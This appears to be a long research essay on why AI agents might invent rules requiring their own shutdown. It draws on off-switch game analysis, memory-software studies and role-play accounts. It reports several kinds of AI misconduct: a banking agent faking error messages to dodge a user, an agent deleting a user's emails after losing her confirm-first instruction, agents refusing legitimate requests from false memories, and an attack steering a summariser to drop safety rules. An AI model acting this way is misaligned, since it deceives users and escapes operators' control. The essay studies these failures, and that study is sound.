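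The theorems apply only to agents that meet their conditions, and language models may not. In Rehm's experiment, a model's approval of its own removal depended so heavily on framing that the model hardly had one stable preference about shutdown. Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A human request to stop is evidence that continuing is dangerous, so an agent that cares about the consequences or about human wishes may then want to be shut down. This is a good reply to the worry that agents will resist shutdown, but the same reasoning leads an agent that falsely remembers a request to end itself without good reason, because it treats the remembered request as real.

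One proposed solution, from Thornley and others, is to train agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths. This would remove an agent's own reasons for wanting the button pressed, but it wouldn't stop the agent from obeying a command it wrongly thought it had received. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every task, which has the same problem. If an agent treats disobeying a stop command as infinitely worse than stopping needlessly, even a tiny chance that a remembered command is real is enough to make it stop.

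### Whether a vote for one's own removal causes it

Suppose six of the ten agents in the Emergence World town have voted to remove a seventh, which leaves the proposal one vote short of the 70% it needs. For the seventh agent, abstaining is equivalent to leaving the button alone. Voting yes makes the removal certain, which counts as causing the button press under Thornley's definition. If seven others had already voted yes, the agent's vote would change nothing. An agent that votes before it knows the count has to rely on its estimate of the chance that its vote will be decisive.

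However, Thornley objects to causing a press because it challenges human control of the button, and that reason applies less clearly in the town. Under the rules that Akkil and colleagues describe, an agent that votes for its own removal is using authority it really has. A decisive vote of this kind therefore causes the shutdown without taking the decision away from anyone.

An agent ending itself over an invented rule is unusual enough to need explaining. In Rehm's fishery, agents often wrote general removal rules and learned only afterwards whom the rules would remove. Seven of the eight models were less willing to support their own rule if it removed them than if it removed another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% when they removed Qwen itself.

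A town could avoid the problem by barring agents from voting on their own removal. The other residents would then decide, and the agent could only accept or resist their decision. With ten residents, a 70% threshold would require seven of the other nine votes, so the six in the example wouldn't be enough.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure whether to stop can ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it has an incentive to do so. Their game has a human and a robot. The robot wants what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It has a plan that would bring the human a benefit U, which may be negative, and it chooses between three options:

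- It can act without asking, which has an expected value of E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by telling the human about the plan and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the human judges correctly and asking has no drawbacks, the human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U might be either positive or negative.

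Suppose U is either +10 or −5 for an agent, and the agent initially gives +10 a probability of 0.6. It then finds a rule in its notes requiring it to terminate. Nobody made the rule, but the agent treats it as strong evidence that people want it to stop, and lowers that probability to 0.1.

| Probability of +10 and of −5 | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −3.5 | 0 | 1 |

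If the agent could only act or switch itself off, the invented rule would make it switch off. But deferring to the human is still worth 1, because there is a one in ten chance that the human will tell it to carry on. So even an agent that believes the rule should ask before following it. If it were certain that U was negative, asking would be no better or worse than switching itself off.

The agent also had no good reason to change its probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between a human who presses the switch and a lightning strike that cuts the power. The human's decision is evidence about U because it depends on U, whereas the lightning strike is not evidence about U. An invented rule is more like the lightning strike. If the agent wrote the rule down as a guess, the guess already reflected whatever evidence the agent had, so reading the note later gives it no new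 evidence.

### Where the argument for asking fails

Human error can reverse the result. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer one time in five. At the original odds, deferring is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2, or 4.4, which still beats acting. After the agent adopts the invented rule, deferring is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5, or −0.1, which is slightly worse than switching off. The rule therefore leads the agent to end itself without asking a supervisor it would previously have consulted.

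Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this pattern with a more realistic human, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. An agent that expects its plan to do harm will switch itself off if it is confident enough and the human is unreliable enough. (Their example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch at all.) If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, its incentive to defer is

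σ² × (how strongly the human's choices respond to U) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrules the agent)

where μ is the value the agent expects and σ² is the variance, a measure of its uncertainty. A firmly held invented rule lowers σ² and so weakens the incentive to ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is fallible, an agent will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants.

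Asking may also interrupt someone or delay the work. The invented rule reduces the advantage of asking from 2 (6 rather than 4) to 1 (1 rather than 0). If the interruption or delay subtracts 1.5, the agent should ask before it adopts the rule but not after. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for the agent's question and the human's review. Its human may also lack information that the agent has, and so shut down a good plan. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and learns from rewards when a question is worthwhile. The original off-switch game is a special case in which the human always checks.

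If an agent runs overnight while its operator is asleep, deferring means waiting for an answer that may not come in time. If the agent treats waiting as impossible, it has to choose between acting, which is worth −3.5, and switching off, which is worth 0, so it switches off. A pause that the operator could reverse in the morning would be better than either, but the game doesn't include that option.

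The argument also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that deference depends on this as well as on accurate beliefs, because an agent that can learn the same thing elsewhere has less reason to keep the human involved. Persistent memory can look like another source. If an agent's notes wrongly record that the operator ordered a shutdown, the agent may see no point in asking.

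The robot in the game cares only about what is good for the human, so it treats a rule as evidence of what the human wants and has a reason to ask. An agent that believes it must follow a rule regardless of what anyone now wants lacks that reason.

### How many of an agent's shutdowns are justified

How often an agent's shutdowns are justified depends partly on how common invented rules are compared with real commands, so it can't be measured only by testing whether the agent obeys valid commands. In a hypothetical example, an agent runs for 100,000 sessions. A valid shutdown command arrives in 100 of them, and the agent obeys 95 times. An invented rule that calls for termination appears in 999 of the remaining 99,900 sessions (1%). The table compares an agent that obeys 1% of these rules with one that obeys 30%.

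| | Obeys 1% of invented rules | Obeys 30% of invented rules |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 95 | 95 |
| Resistance | 5 | 5 |
| Unfounded self-termination | 10 | 300 |
| Normal operation | 99,890 | 99,600 |
| Share of shutdowns that are justified | 90% | 24% |

Both agents obey 95% of valid commands, so a test that used only valid commands would give them the same score. Their overall accuracy is also close, since the first agent does the right thing in 99.99% of sessions and the second in 99.7%. The difference appears only in the sessions where the agent stopped.

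Real commands are rare in this example, so unfounded shutdowns outnumber justified ones once an agent obeys only about 9.5% of invented rules. If it obeyed them as readily as Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the planted requests, which are a different kind of false order, only about one in ten of its shutdowns would be justified. An operator who found such an agent switched off could reasonably assume that nobody had told it to stop.

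## How persistent memory turns a guess into a rule

An agent can invent a rule gradually. It might write down a reasonable guess about why something happened, and the guess can then change slightly each time the agent or its memory software rewrites it.

### One false rule, from log entry to policy

Suppose an agent audits a company's accounts every night. One night an audit fails, and a minute later the agent's process ends. The real cause is a server restart that has nothing to do with the audit, but the agent doesn't know that. This is what could happen to its memory over the next month:

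| Day | Event | Text in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process ends just after a failed audit | Audit failed 02:14. Process ended 02:15. |
| 2 | The agent guesses at the cause | The operator may have wanted this stopped. |
| 2 | The memory software extracts facts from the session | The operator stopped the run after a failed audit. |
| 9 | The software summarises the week | Runs stop after a failed audit. |
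| 16 | The agent tidies its notes into a list of working rules | Agents must stop after a failed audit. |
| 23 | An audit fails, and the agent retrieves the rule and ends its process | Stopped after failed audit, as required. |
| 30 | The same thing happens again | Failed-audit rule applied twice without problems. |

The first rewrite leaves out the doubt, and the weekly summary no longer mentions the operator, so the agent doesn't know whom to ask. The change from "stop" to "must stop" matters most, because it turns a claim about past events, which the agent could have checked against the server's records, into a rule that it can't check that way.

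None of these edits looks reckless, since a summary has to leave something out and "may have" is easy to drop. Researchers have reproduced most of the steps in experiments, though usually one at a time and in settings unrelated to shutdown.

### Losing the doubt and the source

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what memory software stored when given casual remarks, such as one that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. Two of the products, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to turn conversations into separate facts. Both stored all five phrasings of the remark as a flat statement that Alice had administrator access. A third system, which stored each message word for word, kept the original remark.

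Kwon then gave an agent that handled access requests differently worded memories about Alice, who really had only viewer permissions, the lowest level. When the memory was a flat statement that she was an administrator, all five models granted every request an administrator could make. When the wording was "probably" an administrator, the two Anthropic models granted her nothing beyond her real permissions, but the other three still granted some requests. Naming a source made little difference, except that one model became more cautious when the claim came from a user. Four of the five models treated "reportedly an admin" exactly like the flat statement.

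The agents also followed false restrictions, which are closer to an invented rule. When Alice was an administrator but the memory wrongly listed her as a viewer, all three models in this test refused her legitimate requests. So the agents acted on any confident statement in memory, rather than simply being inclined to say yes.

Kwon built these scenarios by hand, and the agent usually had nothing to consult except the memory. The scenarios show that an agent can obey a confidently worded false memory, but not how often agents do so in ordinary use.

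*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies "authority collapse", in which memory software keeps a claim but drops the information about its source that limits what an agent may do with it. The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that gave it no authority, such as an outside document. Some pairs tested whether an outside procedure would become a standing rule, and others whether an assistant's suggestion would become the user's decision.

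In tests of seven ways of writing memories with seven models each, authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, though a single case was enough for a combination to count. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority they shouldn't have had, and the rates in those 48 combinations ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%.

However, the average is low mostly because the software dropped 74% of these claims. About two-thirds of the claims it kept gained false authority. When the researchers told a basic version of the software to keep the claim, the share of all claims that gained false authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%, which was again about two-thirds of those kept. An agent that infers a rule about its own shutdown would presumably mark it as worth keeping, so 55.8% may be the better guide to such cases.

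Zhan and colleagues also tested what agents did with these memories. Without the source, agents took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and took the same action in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it. The stored sentence gave them no way to tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the sentence reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%, which fits Kwon's finding that models pay little attention to sources. (Separate labels recording each memory's authority worked much better.)

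An agent can even mistake someone else's conclusion for its own. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent resumed work from a summary that another model call had written. The agent wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim from the summariser that it had never checked. The paper compares this to choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly swap the option a person chose for the one they rejected, and most people fail to notice and then justify a choice they never made. The agent in the audit example could likewise come to "remember" confirming its rule with the operator.

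### Reflexion and the mug that became a tomato

So far the memory software has caused most of the damage, but agents also write false notes themselves, especially when they try to explain their own failures. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such notes in Reflexion, a 2023 design that lets an agent learn without retraining. After a failed attempt at a task, the model writes a short critique of what went wrong, called a reflection, and the software adds it to the agent's context for the next attempt. Reflexion solved 91% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflections.

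Dixit and colleagues analysed existing logs of Reflexion agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo. The agents had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household where they find and move objects. In 50 of these tasks the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. The researchers measured two things:

- **Confabulation.** They counted a reflection as confabulated if it didn't mention the object that the task was about.
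- **Repetition.** The Reflection Repetition Rate is the share of reflections, leaving out the first, that are at least 85% similar to an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near-copies, the rate is 0.75.

An environment counted as frozen if its rate was 0.5 or more, meaning that the agent's memory had stopped changing (the task itself stayed the same throughout). Of the 50 environments, 16 were frozen. These took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others. The agents wrote 121 reflections in the frozen environments, and none mentioned the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

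The test for confabulation is crude, because a reflection such as "I should have searched the shelves first" can be true without naming the object. The tomato case is much better evidence, because the agent replaced its task with another and kept pursuing the new one.

Frozen memories might also just be a sign of difficult tasks. To check, the researchers reran all 16 environments and wiped the agent's memory before each trial. The agent solved two of them in 1 trial each, where it had needed 7 and 8 trials with memory. In the other 14, it still did not succeed within ten trials, and the researchers concluded that these tasks were too hard for it.

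The two successes suggest that the false memories were holding the agent back, but two is a small sample, and the comparison is between old logs and new runs. Luck may also explain part of the difference, since the original agent began with an empty memory too and failed its first attempt. The other 14 cases are harder to interpret. The paper lists how many trials each took to solve in the original runs, with ten taking nine or fewer, yet it counts none of the 16 as solved. If the agent did solve those ten with its memory and failed without it, either the memory was helping or the new runs differed in some other way.

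Dixit and colleagues attribute frozen memories to feedback that doesn't explain why the agent failed. In ALFWorld, an agent learns only that it failed and has to guess why. On HumanEval, it sees which test its program failed, and only 4 of the 23 problems they examined (17%) had frozen memories. The rate was 32% in ALFWorld and 82% in a simulated online shop that reported only success or failure. Household chores, shopping and programming differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

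Another version of the experiment replaced the agent's self-diagnosis with a program that picked out the failed actions from the log. The agent then named the right object in 86% of its reflections, and the average repetition rate in the frozen ALFWorld environments fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Much of the improvement in naming was to be expected, because the new prompt restated the task and asked the agent to name exact objects. The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 environments. A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections under the ordinary Reflexion design but solved only 2 environments. Both models are very old by late-2026 standards, and current ones probably don't confuse mugs with tomatoes this way.

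### Three preconditions, and whether they are needed

According to Dixit and colleagues, an agent is vulnerable to this problem when it receives feedback that reports only success or failure, writes its own reflections, and later retrieves those reflections from memory. The audit agent met all three conditions. Its feedback was even less informative than "failed", because its process ended without any message.

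The experiments on memory software suggest that a guess can become a rule even when nobody tells the agent it failed and it writes no reflections. Under those conditions, Kwon's agents still came to treat a casual remark as a fact and obeyed it. Persistent retrieval is harder to do without, because a false rule that never returns to the context can't affect later sessions.

Dixit and colleagues argue that the problem would be worse in ExpeL, a design that extends Reflexion by distilling experience into a shared list of rules. A false reflection in Reflexion affects one task, but they argue that a false rule in ExpeL would become entrenched after two votes of agreement, and the agent would then apply it everywhere. They ran no experiments on ExpeL and list it as future work. The argument is plausible because a shared list spreads whatever is in it, but a shared rule is also applied in more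 situations that could show it to be wrong.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that one false note can do lasting harm. Agents in a block-building world learned by writing notes in memory files. One of the weakest tower builders had noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The agents had recorded different false beliefs, and some had recorded none, so an operator couldn't predict one agent's errors by reading another's notes.

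### Repetition that looks like confirmation

The tower builder could have discovered its mistake by placing a few blocks. An agent with a false rule about stopping can't test the rule so easily, because each time it obeys, the run ends and it never finds out what would have happened if it had continued.

As an agent follows an invented rule, its memory fills with examples of the rule being applied. *Belief Memory* (2026) calls this self-reinforcing error, in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and its actions produce observations that seem to support that conclusion. The paper attributes the error to memory systems that treat each observation as the truth and discard the alternatives.

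Suppose the audit agent at first gives the rule a 20% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then stops three times and nobody complains. If it thinks silence is twice as likely when the rule is real, it doubles the odds each time and reaches 2 to 1, or about 67%. But if nobody reads the logs, silence is equally likely either way, so the three stops give no evidence for the rule and the probability should still be 20%.

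Other agents can add to the effect. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studied agents that read outside material during background runs and saved some of it without reliably recording its source. Signs that others agreed with the material were especially effective at influencing the agents. The paper compares this to the sleeper effect, in which people forget that a claim came from an unreliable source but are still influenced by it.

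Emergence World had a tool that let an agent share a memory directly with another agent nearby. If several residents had passed around a false law, such as the false claims about rejected proposals in the mixed town, an agent might have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation, even though every copy came from the same error.

### Where the text sits in the prompt

In most agents, the operator's instructions go into the system prompt, a part of the context that models are trained to treat as authoritative. If the software also puts the agent's own notes there, the model can treat a guess in those notes as equally authoritative.

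Emergence World put each agent's stored text in its system prompt at every turn. The prompt outline that Akkil and colleagues published gives every memory a number and a date, but it has no field for who made the claim or what evidence supports it.

The "soul" entries had their own section, which the researchers' outline describes as "core identity truths that override all other context", though the agents may have seen slightly different wording. Agents had instructions to use soul entries very rarely, for their deepest convictions. But an agent could add one with a single tool call, and the published tool list shows no vote or approval requirement.

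Agents had to look up the town's actual laws with a tool, but an agent that had written an invented law into its soul would have seen it on every turn, under a heading that put it above everything else. Nobody has published Mira's soul entries, so it is unknown whether this played any part in its vote.

Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that an agent can change its behaviour at once by editing a file that describes its own character, whereas people don't change immediately when they write down who they want to be. Because the software loads the file into every session, it works more as a set of rules than as a record.

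### Deleting the rule may not be enough

If the false rule is in a file, an operator can find and delete it, but by then the agent may have written other notes while following it. Tallam studied this problem in a small experiment with gpt-4.1-mini as the agent. The agent started with a self-description that included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that included instructions to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum, then let the agent build up memories from conversations with users who wanted quick answers. Finally, Tallam restored the original description without deleting the memories.

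The agent answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch that might break a customer's system. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on how strongly it showed the decisive style and how well it matched the agent's current self-description.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
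| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Built up | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam summarises the result with a hysteresis ratio, which is the share of a change that remains after someone undoes its apparent cause. A ratio of 0 means that the behaviour went back to normal, and 1 means that restoring the description had no effect. Here the score had risen by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of these remained:

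(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment is preliminary, as Tallam says. It used five hand-written tasks and one family of models, which also supplied the judge. The users had also explicitly asked for speed, and one told the agent to remember that their team valued it over completeness, so an agent that still gave quick answers may have been respecting a real request. Tallam also didn't test a careful agent that had the same conversations without ever having its description changed. Such an agent might have scored 5.4 too, which would mean that the memories alone explained the score and the edited description had no lasting effect.

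Either way, the memories outweighed much of the restored description. An operator who deletes the rule "agents must stop after a failed audit" should therefore also look for memory entries like "stopped after failed audit, as required", because the agent could infer the same rule from them again.

### The opposite error: losing a real rule

Memory can also lose a rule that someone actually made. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started rapidly deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reports that the agent ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

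Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the director's explanation. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which summarises a context that has grown too long, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

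Accounts of the damage vary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while a conference speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The cause isn't fully settled either, because the explanation rests on Yue's own diagnosis. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one.

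*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows in a controlled test that her explanation is at least possible. It gave an agent almost the same request, with the condition that the agent not act until told to. The agent complied until its context was compacted. The summary left out the condition and wrongly changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked it to continue, the agent deleted ten emails.

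This kind of loss seems to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints in the study's test suite. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

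The same study found that compaction hardly affected task scores for models with very long context windows. A developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its work could easily miss the problem. The finding also weakens one of the arguments in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which suggests that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes the loss of constraints. Part of its evidence is that agents solved as many programming tasks when the software replaced old material with placeholders as when it wrote summaries. But if losing constraints barely changes task scores, comparing those scores can't show which method loses more constraints.

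*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes losing an instruction through compaction from overlooking one in a long context. A model may recover an overlooked instruction after a reminder or a second look because the text is still there, but compaction removes the text. The paper also describes an attack in which someone steers the summariser into dropping a genuine safety rule. The attacker doesn't need to plant a false instruction, so a filter that looks only for suspicious text in memory would find nothing.

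Invented rules can get lost in summaries too, and most guesses probably disappear before they become rules. Whether a rule survives depends largely on where it is stored. Suppose the audit agent's operator had typed on the first day that it should always ask before ending a run. That instruction exists only in the conversation, so compaction may remove it, while the agent's own list of rules is in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. If the instruction is gone when the audit fails on day 23, the agent will find only the rule it invented.

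## Why an agent would invent a rule against itself

Memory software can preserve a false rule, but that doesn't explain why the rule would require the agent to end itself. In the audit example, the rule did so because the process happened to end after a failed audit. Without such a coincidence, an agent might still invent the rule to escape conflicting instructions, or because it is playing a character who would die at that point in the story. It might also be mistaken about the rules.

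### A way out of conflicting instructions

In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied what a bank's customer-service agent does when it can't obey all its instructions at once. Sometimes the agent invents an outside obstacle and presents it as fact, a behavior the researchers call constraint-evasive fabrication.

The researchers became interested after a deployment test of an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent had to check a one-time password before giving out billing data, and it resisted several attempts to get around the check. Then the user wrote that "the LLM connection will die" if it withheld the information. The agent answered with what looked like a Python error message, and sent two more when the user kept asking. Once the user offered to supply the password, it responded normally again. The researchers call this behavior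 thanatosis, the biological term for playing dead.

The researchers state that no such errors existed anywhere in the system. The messages support this, because their memory addresses contain the letter w, which can't occur in the hexadecimal numbers that Python prints. But confidentiality prevents the researchers from releasing the code or data, so nobody outside the bank can rule out a real fault. The faked crash also never recurred in their controlled experiments.

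In those experiments, software blocked the one action that the customer wanted, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then closed off the agent's honest responses step by step. This table combines their runs for the billing department:

| Honest responses closed off | Turns | Turns with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| None (levels 0 to 3) | 360 | 0 |
| Reading out data from its prompt (level 4) | 60 | 0 |
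| Also admitting to being an AI (level 5) | 300 | 22 |
| Also citing bank policy (level 6) | 30 | 4 |
| Also retracting earlier claims (level 7) | 300 | 100 |

Six of the eight longest sessions, at levels 5 and 7, contained fabrications, ranging from 1 turn in 60 to 30 in 60. In one session the agent blamed an "audit restriction", then a slow hand-off between two computer systems. Its prompt said only that the records were loading.

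Rodríguez and colleagues call these inventions spontaneous, which seems too strong. Level 2 allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations, and level 3 hinted at fabrication. Each level added to the one before, so the later prompts apparently contained both. Level 7 supplied sample excuses and fragments of error messages, which the model completed. Still, the permission and the hints produced no fabrications while the agent could respond honestly, so removing the honest options does seem to have mattered.

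The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests. The researchers count no fabrications at level 4, but they report that the agent was already citing nonexistent audit restrictions there. They also say that a compliance officer persona didn't fabricate at level 5 because it could honestly reply that it wasn't authorised to comment. That would be good evidence for their explanation, but their appendix quotes a fabrication by the same persona at the same level.

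In another test, the agent received the customer's real balance partway through. It used the figure if it hadn't yet made anything up, but after three turns of fabrication it ignored the figure and kept blaming the system. This result rests on six single trials, but if it replicates, an agent that has begun to rely on an invented obstacle may not drop it when shown the truth.

The researchers argue that training on human feedback makes fabrication a last resort but can't eliminate it. Helpfulness pushes the model to give some explanation, and consistency discourages it from admitting that an earlier one was false. They add that no existing safety benchmark tests agents whose constraints can't all be satisfied. They tested only one model and trained none, so the claim about training is a conjecture. They suggest training models to admit when they are stuck, which might well work.

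An invented shutdown rule could resolve a conflict in much the same way. Suppose the audit agent must complete every audit and never report unverified figures, but a file is missing. A rule that agents shut down after a failed audit would give it something it was allowed to do. But the banking agent only pretended to be down, and it resumed work as soon as the pressure eased, which an agent that ends itself can't do. The study therefore shows that conflict can produce false excuses, but not that a model will end itself by acting on one.

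Conflicting instructions do not explain Mira's case well. In their published prompts, Akkil and colleagues told agents that they could gain influence by punching or intimidating others, then warned that physical violence was criminal. But agents could also gain influence by writing blog posts. The constitution required them to take part in votes, and Mira could have met that duty by voting no.

Conflicting instructions would probably not be the cause if agents invented shutdown rules just as often when their instructions were compatible and they were free to report a problem.

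### Playing a character who dies

A language model learns to continue text, and much of the text it learns from is about people. Many stories contain remorseful wrongdoers who accept death, often in the name of a law or a code of honour. A model playing such a character might invent a law to fit the scene.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot that seems to want to survive is playing a human character with a survival instinct, and needn't have that instinct itself. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that seems to want to die. The paper is mainly about base models, which haven't been further trained as assistants, and it leaves open how well the idea fits models that have.

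In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this idea to assistants. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, they started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about its secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips", the stock goal of a rogue AI, which its training is very unlikely to have rewarded. In another, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blazer.

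Two observations are relevant to self-termination. Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult coding tasks. Fiction also seldom shows an AI that is comfortable with being turned off, so a model that draws on fiction for how an AI ends will mostly find dramatic examples.

Emergence World's prompts encouraged drama. They gave each agent a personality and a list of close bonds and tensions, and told it to name its mood at the end of every turn. Mira's role was to run social experiments, spread strategic information and learn to predict other agents well enough to "engineer specific outcomes". Every agent was told to favour action over talk, and its ultimate goal was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Agents were to use the arson tool only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", wording that treats the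 model as an actor playing a part. After the fires and the break-up that news reports describe, voting for its own removal and leaving a farewell message would fit Mira's role, both as a last scene and as a last experiment.

However, the same prompts told Mira to live and thrive. The Mira in the all-Gemini town had the same role and ran on the same model, yet it was still alive at the end of the published run. If role-play explains the vote, events in the mixed town must have made death fit the story. That's possible, but almost any ending can seem to fit a story in hindsight.

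Critics of the role-play view dispute that these characters are fleeting. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats them as stable profiles with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. If that is right, calling a vote "only role-play" explains less than it seems to, because a character that consistently believes in a law will consistently act on it. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has goals beyond the character's. The software carries out a tool call whether or not the model made it in character.

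Role-play and error can produce the same sentence. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Likewise, a model that writes a character who believes in a removal law may represent the law as false, or may mistakenly represent it as true.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to tell these apart by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score how strongly the model represents a statement as true. They then had models play historical figures and scored falsehoods those figures would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an ether.

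Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character's identity every time, but barely changed its internal representation of what is true. Even after training on 300 in-character answers per figure, scores for period falsehoods rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The model defended these claims 14% of the time when challenged. By comparison, in a version made broadly misaligned by training on bad examples, scores for falsehoods about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time.

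If an agent cites a law in character, a probe might show that the model treats the law as false, and the agent might back down when someone questions it. This may not work for a simulated town, because the model learned about ether in training, but its only source for the town's laws is the text it is given. The probe may also measure how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model believes it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Google hasn't released the weights of Gemini 3 Flash, so outsiders can't probe the model that Mira ran on.

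A simpler test for role-play is to remove the story and give the agent a dull accounting job, with no personality or relationships. If it invents the same rule at the same rate, role-play is probably not the cause.

### A plain mistake about the rules

An agent may also get a rule wrong by accident. In Emergence World, agents had to finish every turn by calling a tool named set_mood_and_terminate, so their prompts did contain a rule that they must "terminate", meaning end the turn. A small error in summarizing that rule could turn it into a rule about ending themselves. There is no evidence that this happened to Mira.

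The town's laws also left gaps. Under Article 3, stagnation was a breach of the social contract, and an agent that failed to achieve its goals lost its say over resources. The description of the punching tool warned of "consequences" without naming any. An agent that knew arson was a crime but didn't know the penalty might have assumed it was removal.

On this explanation, agents would invent rules about all sorts of things, such as which day to file a report, and rules requiring an agent to end itself would be nothing special. Nobody would notice most invented rules, but the operator would hear about one that concerned shutdown, even if only one in a hundred did.

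People make similar mistakes without any motive. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby and colleagues had participants read a list of names that weren't famous. A day later, the participants were more likely to judge those names famous, because the names felt familiar and they had forgotten why. According to Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993), people usually infer where a memory came from using qualities such as how vivid it is, rather than retrieving a label that tells them, and they sometimes infer wrongly.

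People also give false reasons for what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Gazzaniga and LeDoux studied a patient whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. The right half saw a snow scene, and the patient's left hand picked out a picture of a shovel. The left half, which controls speech, had seen only a chicken's claw. The patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

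These findings suggest that an agent may invent a rule after making the decision the rule seems to explain. An agent could vote for its own removal because of a quirk in its prompt, then write down a rule that would have justified the vote. The false rule wouldn't have caused that vote, but it could affect later decisions once the agent read it again.

The comparison with people shows that a false reason or a misplaced memory needn't involve a motive or an intent to deceive, but it doesn't show that models make these errors in the same way. A person judging where a memory came from has traces of the original experience to go on, whereas an agent whose software didn't store the source is more like someone who finds an unsigned note. An operator can also delete the agent's stored note and run the agent again, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

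Error alone would be a poor explanation for invented rules if they were about shutdown far more often than the real rules around them, or if an agent cited a false rule right after reading the correct one.

### Why the agent's own account can't settle it

The agent's written reasons may not show which of these explanations is right. An agent making an excuse, a model writing a character's diary, and an agent that had the law wrong would all cite the law, and could all produce the same entry.

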